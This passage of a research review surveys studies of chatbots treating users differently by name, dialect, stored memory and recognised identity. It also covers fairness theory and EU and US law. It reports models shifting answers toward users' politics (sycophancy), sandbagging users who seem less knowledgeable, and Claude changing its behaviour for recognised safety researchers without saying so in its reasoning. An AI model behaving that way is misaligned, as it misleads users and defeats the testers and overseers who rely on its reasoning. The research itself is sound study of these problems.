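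Some of the 0.12-point difference may be reasonable simplification. The judge used the same checklist for both wordings, and someone who asks in everyday terms why bones weaken after menopause may not want to know about bone-dissolving cells. But the scoring also covered risks and next steps, which matter to any reader.

Xu and colleagues then told the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone while adapting their language, similar to the factual floor in the smoking audit. Claude's average score improved by about 8 percent and Qwen's by about 6 percent, while DeepSeek's worsened slightly. These averages cover all users, so they do not show whether the gap between users with high and low health literacy narrowed.

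### Why the findings differ in size

The studies' main results range from a gap of 77 points to less than half a point, largely because the studies gave models different tasks. The gaps tend to shrink as style becomes less relevant to the task. Style is direct evidence of whether a text sounds professional, weak evidence of whether its writer is hireable, and almost irrelevant to whether a bank charged the wrong fee. A complaint also contains facts that can settle the decision, while a tweet gives a model little besides style to judge.

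The studies also use different measures. Kearney and colleagues' sensitivity score of nearly 50 percent is the share of questions with any detectable difference, which can be as small as a few hundred dollars in salary. The patient-message studies mostly count changed answers, as Priest's disagreement rate does, so a 7-point shift caused by typos is not comparable with his 0.5-point gap between groups. It is more comparable with his disagreement rate of 2.6 to 6.3 percent, although the 7-point figure excludes changes that happened by chance and his rate does not.

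Borderline cases also produce larger effects. Kearney and colleagues looked for medical and legal questions on which the models were undecided, whereas Priest used ordinary complaints, most of which gave little reason to award money. His averages better reflect a company's overall caseload, but wording is more likely to decide the outcome for a customer with a borderline complaint.

The studies also differed in how, and how much, they changed the texts. Törnberg's versions had several features of African American English in a few sentences, while Priest's complaints suggested the writer's age, education and status in otherwise standard American English. Since models judge speakers of African American English harshly, a complaint in that dialect might produce a larger gap than any Priest measured. Repeating his experiment with dialect versions checked by native speakers would test this.

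## Do memory and recognised names change the answers?

The models in those experiments had only a message or a conversation. Everyday chatbots often have more information, such as a name, an email address and notes from months of earlier chats. This information can change the answers, usually slightly and often without any sign in the reply that it was used.

### How a chatbot gets a user's identity

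A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the product around it has to add any stored details to the user's new message. A stored memory therefore reaches the model in much the same way as the biographies in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment, except that the user may not know it has been added.

ChatGPT's Memory feature can save details about users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of 2,050 memories from 80 users unprompted. In one of the paper's examples, someone writes "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT stores the preference. The feature also combines information from past conversations, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Users are not anonymous even with memory off, because the model often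 still receives their full name, rough location and data about how they use the product.

Programming assistants have other sources of information about the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives the model the email address of the user's account, as Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues describe in a 2026 study for the research organisation Transluce. Claude Code also keeps memory files about the user. A model working on someone's computer can find their name in a folder title or in another program's settings.

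*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people building software with ChatGPT. Fifteen knew that information could carry over between conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Participants generally liked personalization when it saved them effort and disliked it when irrelevant personal details kept coming back.

### Why tests through an API can miss it

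Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but an ordinary API request doesn't draw on a user's account, stored memories or chat history. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that companies often update their models without announcing it, so even a test of the real chatbot can soon be out of date.

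A chatbot and an API can give different results even without memory. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chatbot and the API. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. The researchers had turned off memory and chat history, so neither can explain the gap. Changing the API's settings, or adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests, did not reliably remove the gap. Some of it may come from comparing slightly different models, since companies do not reveal exactly which version a chatbot is running.

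An outside researcher can add an invented profile to an API request, but this only approximates how a product uses a real profile. To study memory as users experience it, researchers need access to the company's systems or to users' accounts.

### The same request under different names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the user's name. They studied fairness to the person using the chatbot, whereas most earlier work had looked at people whom a model was judging, such as job applicants. They took the first messages of real conversations and had six models answer them again as if the user had a different name, chosen to suggest a gender and one of four racial groups. The models received the name through Memory or through Custom Instructions, a profile that users can write.

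GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies to the same message, so that people didn't have to read private chats. It looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The rate of harmful stereotypes is the share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype minus the share that fit its reverse, so chance differences cancel out, as they do in Priest's group gap. GPT-4o was not told which reply belonged to which name. In an earlier version of the test it was told, and it labelled almost every difference a harmful stereotype.

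The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was about 0.1 percent or less in a random sample of chats. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where it was above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 percent for every other model. The quality of answers, including their accuracy, did not differ significantly by gender or race. Names stored in Memory produced about twice as many harmful stereotypes as names in Custom Instructions, so the way a product passes a name to the model can matter as well as the name.

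Some differences were too slight for any one user to notice. GPT-4o rated the language in replies to women as simpler in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o about which reply was simpler only 58 percent of the time, so this small gap may partly reflect how GPT-4o rates simplicity.

The study also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for Melissa, and with chromosomes and genetic algorithms for Anthony. The finished model gave both the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across the tasks tested, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning as after it. This supports the idea that later training suppresses some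 associations that models learn from text, at least when a name is the cue.

These low rates do not show that ChatGPT treated everyone alike. The study changed only the name, while real users also differ in their topics and writing style. It used only the first message of each conversation, so it could not detect differences that build up over a long exchange. Its results are less certain for race than for gender, because GPT-4o's judgements matched people's less closely on race. The chats were private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same data.

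OpenAI has tested for first-person fairness since then, and the GPT-5.5 system card, which describes the company's tests of the model, lists an evaluation under that name. Outside researchers have continued to find name bias in other tasks. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse had six models choose between two names to complete a sentence. The choices depended most on gender, followed by age, popularity and race. This test concerns how models treat the people they write about, which may differ from how they treat the people they write to. A name also cannot stand in for every other sign of identity, because results can depend on which cue a study uses, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates.

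### Election answers with memory on and off

In April 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news people get from chatbots. The Princeton researchers tested something close to this in the last four days before that year's US midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, so the answers could draw on whatever ChatGPT had stored about them.

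The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants had told the researchers about their politics beforehand, but the researchers did not tell ChatGPT. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing whether memory had been on.

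To allow for chance variation, the researchers took the average difference between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average difference between two answers without memory. The remaining effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The answers also moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. The average would shift by the same amount if one answer in twelve moved by one point and the rest stayed the same.

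The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Center for Information Technology Policy found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attributes the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised. For example, two accurate answers about tariffs could differ in emphasis if one began with consumer prices and the other with factory jobs.

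The researchers warn that their results are preliminary and the numbers may change. They found strong evidence that memory made a difference (p < .001) and weaker evidence that answers moved towards the user's party (p < .05). A constant political lean in the judges would not explain either result, because it would affect a user's answers equally with memory on and off. The audit may have missed some personalization, since ChatGPT could still have had a user's name and location when memory was off.

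The cause of the slant is unclear. ChatGPT may have inferred people's politics from earlier conversations, or it may have given more space to subjects they often discussed. A study described by MIT News, which used two weeks of people's real conversations with a model, offers some support for the first explanation. Models mirrored users' political views more closely only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. But a person's favourite subjects can also reveal their party, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The study also found that in personal advice, previous conversation made four of the five models more agreeable, and a short stored profile of the user had the largest effect.

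A shift of 0.08 points in a single answer is unlikely to change anyone's vote. It could matter more if it recurs across many answers, because surveys cited by the Princeton researchers suggest that 8 to 40 percent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the question's wording. An ordinary audit for political bias could easily miss the shift because answers to Democrats moved one way and answers to Republicans the other. The average over all users could look neutral even though each side received answers slightly closer to its own views.

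### Personalization without a mention

Users could allow for this slant more easily if ChatGPT indicated when it was using their history, but it often does not. The Princeton researchers cite a 2026 paper by Chang and Chen as evidence that personalization can affect a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot does not directly refer to it.

Product instructions can encourage this silence. The message that OpenAI used in 2024 to pass Custom Instructions to its models described the user's profile as irrelevant to 99 percent of requests. It instructed the models not to acknowledge that the profile existed unless a request was directly related to it. This rule is reasonable, since few people want a chatbot to mention their job in every reply. But a model can follow the rule and still let the profile influence what it emphasises.

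Asking users whether they are satisfied may not reveal the influence either. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot. In one condition, the chatbot had a memory of the user and instructions to personalize its answers without saying so. Participants in this condition and those in the control group rated the answers equally appropriate and the chatbot equally competent.

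### When the model recognises the user

If a name belongs to someone who appears in the model's training data, it can convey more than gender or race. Zhong and colleagues studied this with 280 user identities in four groups of 70. One group was well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers. Another had the same employers but invented names, which helped to separate the effect of recognising a person from that of their workplace. The other two were celebrities from outside AI and invented members of the general public.

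The researchers gave Claude each identity through the channels that Claude Code normally uses, including an email address and a memory file. They then set four tasks in which the user's identity should not have mattered:

- choosing what to do in an ethical dilemma, then stating how confident it was that it would really act that way
- estimating its chance of solving a very hard exam question
- grading another AI answer from 1 to 10
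- responding to borderline requests, which could be harmless or harmful depending on the user's purpose

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 the other tasks, with about 100 items in each.

Claude was less confident in itself with well-known AI figures than with the general public. On average, it put its chance of acting as it had said 1.4 percentage points lower, and its chance of solving the exam questions 1.5 points lower. Its grades were also 0.11 points lower, and it used its optional written reasoning 4 percentage points more often when asked how confident it was about the dilemmas. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction. On borderline requests, Claude refused outright at the same average rate, but it treated some individuals with more suspicion than ordinary users and others with less.

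A few identities had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. The 23 well-known safety researchers among the 280 identities accounted for the five largest overall shifts and eight of the ten largest. The differences arose in the models, and Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that any of these people had sought them.

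The most extreme of 280 results is partly due to chance, so it needs a separate test. Zhong and colleagues ran one on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with two ordinary users and two invented Anthropic employees. Twenty-two of the models reported lower confidence for Askell than for the ordinary users, and 16 of these differences were statistically significant. Grades were also lower in nearly every model. The invented employees had a weaker and less consistent effect, so some of the shift seems to depend on Askell's name.

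The names that matter vary between models. In a full test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers and people at safety organisations again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell ranked only 45th. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI, came first. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second. That person could not have been in any model's training data, so either the employer mattered or the result was partly chance.

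Zhong and colleagues do not know why models treat particular researchers differently, but they think it unlikely that companies trained them to. These researchers' names may often appear in training data alongside discussions of what AI models cannot do or might do wrong, which could prompt a model to express more doubt about itself. That would fit the lower confidence, but nobody has tested it, and the study's method cannot show what internal model of the user, if any, causes the shift.

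The study also cannot show which users got better answers, because it measured Claude's stated confidence rather than its accuracy. The lower confidence may have been more accurate. An early trial found no effect on tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a model had cheated on a test. For grading, three of four long, detailed marking guides also removed the gap between users, but the longest did not.

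### Shifts that do not show in the reasoning

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out why a model behaved as it did. If Claude lowered a grade because it recognised the user, that might appear in its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues had another model check 14,066 samples of reasoning from the main experiment, and it found an explicit mention of who the user was in only 0.84 percent. Anthropic provides only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

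In the tests with Askell's name, older models mentioned the user far more often than most newer ones. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 percent, compared with under 3 percent for the newest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost never mentioned the user, but their answers still shifted significantly.

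A simpler explanation than concealment is that the model may have had nothing to leave out, because most of the effect did not depend on written reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence still fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points for well-known AI figures, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points with reasoning on. For Askell, the drop was about 5 points either way. If so, reading the reasoning would miss the shift for the same reason that GPT-4o gave unreliable answers when asked whether race had affected its recommendations. A model's text need not include what shaped the result.

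Zhong and colleagues used 32 invented employees of leading AI companies and changed only the description of their work. Claude became less confident when the description said that the person tested AI models for misaligned behaviour, sometimes by more than it did for famous researchers. But its reasoning also mentioned the user or the possibility of a test much more often than it did for those researchers, and the shift shrank much more when reasoning was off. Claude seems to have worked out what a stated job might imply in its written reasoning, while a familiar name had most of its effect without such reasoning. Testers who replace real people with job descriptions may therefore see more of the user's influence in a model's reasoning than they would with real people.

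## Which differences between users are unfair or unsafe?

A chatbot treats users differently if it gives Democrats and Republicans slightly different election answers, or if it warns a pregnant woman against a drug it suggests to other people, but only the first seems like a problem. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed ways to tell unfair differences from acceptable ones, but they were thinking of decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and not all of their ideas suit chatbots.

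### Changing only the trait

The best-known test asks whether someone would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it this way:

P(Ŷ if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the decision, A is a protected trait such as race, and X is everything else known about the person. The left side is the chance of a decision for the person as they are, and the right side is the chance of the same decision if their trait had been different. A system is fair if the two are equal for every decision and every value of the trait.

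The simplest way to test a chatbot is to change the user's name or stated race and keep the rest of the message the same, as OpenAI did with names. Counterfactual fairness is a stricter standard, because a person's race may also affect other things about them, such as their dialect. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more to insure red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer overcharges members of that race even though it never considers race. Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, arguably fails this standard too when it misunderstands African American English, even if it never identifies anyone's race.

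Applying the full definition requires knowing what a trait affects. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must choose which alternative worlds to consider. If a female nurse who asks about her salary had been born male, she might have had a different job and asked a different question. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) adds that nobody can apply the definition directly when demographic information is incomplete, as it usually is in a chat.

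A more basic difficulty is that some traits should change the answer. Kusner and colleagues leave the choice of protected traits to whoever applies the test. If age were protected, a model would fail the test for giving a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old different advice about varenicline, even though US regulators have approved the drug only for adults. Protecting expertise would require a model to explain a heart condition the same way to a cardiologist and a patient.

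Ignoring group differences can also make an answer wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require a model to distinguish between groups. In one, the model must choose which headwear a clothing shop with a no-hats rule could forbid an employee to wear. US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab. They also found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

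They also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Whether regulators have approved a drug for teenagers is a question of fact, but whether a chatbot should tell a teenager about a drug that isn't approved for their age depends on values. Developers need to state those values openly so that others can challenge them.

### What users can lose

Unequal treatment can do three kinds of harm. Allocation harms deprive people of money, jobs or other resources, as when a bank's model rejects a valid complaint. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some people, as Rufus did. Representational harms occur when a model demeans or stereotypes a group, as Claude 3 Opus did when it parodied an uneducated user's speech. These harms can overlap, because worse service can lead to lost money. A chatbot rarely hands out money itself, but if it doesn't tell someone about a benefit,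 that person may not claim it.

*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes demeaning content, which can do harm in a single reply, from inadequate representation, which may appear only across many replies. For instance, a model might mostly mention men when it discusses well-paid jobs. Each reply could be reasonable on its own, so a user who sees only a few is unlikely to notice the pattern.

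Closing a gap does not always help the people who were worse off, because a developer can close it by giving everyone less. Yousefi and colleagues found that, with Grok, a factual floor can narrow the gap between age groups while lowering the average number of facts. An audit therefore needs to check the quality of the answers as well as the gap between groups.

### Small gaps at a large scale

A gap too small to matter to one person can affect many people when a model has a billion users. But the same average gap can mean a small loss for many people or a large loss for a few. Priest found a 0.47-percentage-point gap between college and high-school writing styles. If a bank used a model with that gap to decide a million complaints, half in each style, about 2,350 more people would get money in the college group than in the high-school group. Most people in the high-school group would lose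 nothing, but a few would lose an entire payment.

The slant in ChatGPT's election answers may instead have a small effect on each of many users. If it does harm, it probably harms public debate rather than any one voter.

US regulators use the four-fifths rule to screen hiring for unequal outcomes. They divide one group's success rate by that of the most successful group, and treat a ratio below .8 as a warning sign. The ratio for Priest's 0.47-point gap was about .95, but Priest notes that the rule was designed for employment and lets smaller differences count as adverse impact. The ratio also depends on how common the outcome is. If only 2 percent of college-style complaints had won money, the same 0.47-point gap would have given a ratio below .8.

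When a model has many users, there is good reason to look for small gaps in how it treats them and to fix those that are easy to fix, but the number of users does not make a small loss any worse for the person who suffers it.

### When no group loses

In Priest's study, rewording a complaint changed individual decisions far more often than the average gaps between groups would suggest. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues its own interests efficiently. They are wronged if the employer promised to use other criteria, or if the real reason was something like race.

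Creel and Hellman think this changes when many employers use the same system, or different systems trained on similar data. Someone the system misjudges may then be rejected everywhere. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared system does not leave more people without work if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose three people apply to two firms that hire one person each. Each applicant has a one-in-three chance of not getting a job, whether the firms share one random ranking or each use their own. A shared system might also make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because every result depends on one ranking.

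The argument about jobs does not apply well to chatbots because facts, unlike jobs, are not scarce. Leaving a warning out of one person's answer doesn't make it available to someone else. If every popular model leaves it out for the same kind of user, more people miss it than if only one model did. The argument about detection applies better, because fixing one widely used model improves the answers of everyone who relies on it.

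Most of the instability Priest measured is also less systematic than the exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman. If small changes in wording can reverse a decision, the same person won't necessarily lose every time. A chatbot user can rephrase a question and try again, but a bank customer may get only one decision. Another difference is that Creel and Hellman discuss employers and lenders who can choose their own criteria, whereas a bank that has charged a fee by mistake owes the customer a refund. If two versions of that complaint get different decisions, at least one is wrong, even if no group loses on average.

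Arbitrary decisions can also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) studied programs that decide which posts to remove, and found that the chance of an arbitrary decision depended on which group a post was about. Posts about two groups could therefore be removed at the same average rate even if the decisions were less predictable for one group.

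Sometimes variety is better than consistency. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recommends that when developers have no good reason for a design choice, they choose arbitrarily rather than copy everybody else, so that different systems do not all fail the same people. This makes sense for recommending novels, but it makes less sense for answering questions about drug doses, where some answers are clearly better than others.

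### Concerns about alignment

Some differences would be worrying even if they affected every group equally, because they suggest that a model is not behaving as its developers intend, which researchers call an alignment problem. One example is a model whose honesty depends on who is asking. It might correct a misconception for an educated user but endorse it for an uneducated one, even though it can produce the right answer. An accuracy test that never mentions a user would miss this.

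Another example is sycophancy, in which a model fits its answers to what a user seems to believe. A model that flattered Democrats and Republicans equally could mislead both and still pass a test that compares the quality of the answers each group receives. Sycophancy can also go undetected in satisfaction surveys, because people may like hearing that they are right.

Sandbagging users who seem less knowledgeable would also undermine testing. Experts often test models, so their results would make a model look better than it is for other users. The problem could grow as models come to know more than experts in some fields, because nobody could then judge the answers well. However, the clearest evidence of sandbagging comes from old models, and the more recent smoking audit mostly found the opposite.

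Tests with invented users can miss how a model treats real ones. Zhong and colleagues found that job descriptions prompted much more visible reasoning about the user than the names of real researchers did. Tests can also omit the circumstances that make an answer dangerous. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 scored the answers for safety on a seven-point scale, first without information about the user and then with a detailed profile.

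Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When o3 was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as one with a chronic illness, heavy debts and little support, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they scored between 5 and 6. The researchers then added up to five personal details to the questions, either the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones people said they were most likely to mention. Neither set fully closed the gap in scores.

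The exact scores are uncertain because no human experts systematically checked o3's ratings. In the first test, o3 also had information that the models answering the questions lacked, so the low scores do not show that those models failed to account for a danger they had been told about. The profiles were fictional, written by people who reported professional experience in health or finance. But the results show a limit of counterfactual fairness, because giving everyone the same answer can meet that standard and still be unsafe for some users.

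*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) similarly shows, in four case studies, how a system can pass common bias tests and still discriminate in use.

### Four questions and their exceptions

Four questions summarize the debates above: does the trait affect what the right answer is, did the user state the trait or did the model guess it, did the answer lose anything important, and could the user notice and undo the change? These questions are not an established test, and each has exceptions.

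A trait can help predict an outcome without being a fair reason for different advice. Women earn less than men in many jobs, so a model might estimate a woman's salary more accurately by predicting a lower figure. But if it advised her to ask for less, it would help to keep her pay low.

A model's guess about a user is usually a weaker reason to change an answer than something the user has said, but ignoring a guess can be dangerous. If someone mentions their midwife and then asks about a drug that can harm a fetus, the model should raise the possibility of pregnancy. It can tell them what to do if they are pregnant, without assuming that they are.

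An answer can be complete and still do harm. If Claude 3 Opus had answered every science question correctly in its parody of rural speech, it would still have insulted the user.

A difference can be unfair even if users can undo it. Customers could retype a question that Rufus had misunderstood, but speakers of some dialects had to do so more often.

### Four cases

In the smoking audit, the teenagers stated their age, so the models did not have to guess it. Age bears on whether a model should recommend varenicline to a 16-year-old smoker, so different advice is justified. Never mentioning the drug is much harder to defend, because a teenager is unlikely to notice the omission. Yousefi and colleagues do not go as far as calling this difference in answers unfair.

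**Leaving out the basics for an expert** is usually good communication, or at worst a misjudgement, because expertise affects what needs saying and a lung doctor who gets a short answer can easily ask for more. But Yousefi and colleagues point out that a doctor who smokes may know that varenicline exists without ever having considered taking it. They also worry that people who share their background to get a better answer may get a less complete one, which would discourage sharing. A model could reduce both problems by mentioning that it has left out the basics.

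**A second-language speaker given a shorter answer.** A user's English can affect which words the model should use, but it rarely changes which warnings they need. The model often has to guess their ability from a few sentences, and a person can write English badly but read it well. If the shorter answer leaves out a warning, the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. When the missing information matters, this is therefore the clearest case of unfairness of the four. Shorter sentences with the same facts would be fine, and so would a brief answer for someone who asked for one. Existing studies show that models can give worse answers to less fluent prompts, but not how often they leave out warnings because of the writer's English.

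**Emphasis that favours a voter's own side.** A voter's party has no bearing on what a candidate has promised. Their interests may affect which promises to mention first, so a farmer who asks about farming should hear about farming. Any slant in the Princeton study probably came from users' history rather than from anything they said in the test. Even accurate answers can be one-sided, and although users could turn memory off and compare the answers, few would think to do so. The measured effect is small, and since it seems to affect both parties, the main concern is flattery rather than discrimination. A model could avoid much of the problem by using a voter's history to choose topics but not to decide which side's case to emphasise.

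### How far the law reaches

Discrimination law applies more clearly to decisions about people than to answers given to them. European Union law bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It also bans indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Intent does not matter in either case. As an example of indirect discrimination, Hacker and colleagues describe a company that demands flawless German for a job that does not need it, which may exclude mostly people of certain ethnicities. A law firm might be able to justify the same requirement.

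By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives worse answers to people who write imperfect German might indirectly discriminate by ethnicity. Its provider could argue that shorter answers are easier to read, but would have to show that leaving out facts was an appropriate and necessary way to make answers easier to read.

The other three cases fit EU law less well. According to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025), the EU's directives cover ethnicity in many settings and gender in employment and the supply of goods and services. They cover age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment. They therefore don't cover the case of a teenager asking about medication, and they don't cover expertise or party membership at all, though individual countries can adopt stricter rules.

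It is also unclear when an answer counts as a service. Hacker and colleagues note that outside employment, EU discrimination law focuses on goods and services offered to the general public. The law is therefore more likely to cover a public chatbot than a model a law firm has adapted for its own contracts. Many of the rules also concern how resources are allocated, so someone harmed by a biased answer might have to show that they lost an opportunity because of it. In 2024, there was hardly any case law on these questions. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap, because its strictest duties apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring, and most general-purpose chatbots fall outside that category.

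US federal law also covers particular areas, including employment, housing and credit. The main federal law on businesses open to the public lists places such as hotels and restaurants, and does not cover sex discrimination. Hacker and colleagues add that US law generally gives more weight to freedom of speech than European law, which could make chatbot output harder to regulate. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, found that the most common way to regulate AI bias is through a system's outputs, for instance by requiring companies to test or audit them. Such tests and audits could reveal differences that no single user would notice.

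Consumer law may cover some answers that discrimination law does not, because it doesn't require the user to belong to a protected group. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless its benefits outweigh the harm. Harm from a missing warning would be hard for a user to avoid, and under the agency's policy a small harm to many people can be substantial. EU consumer law bans misleading omissions and gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or credulity. But it covers only practices connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, so it would apply more easily to a shopping assistant's recommendations than to a general chatbot's answer about politics.
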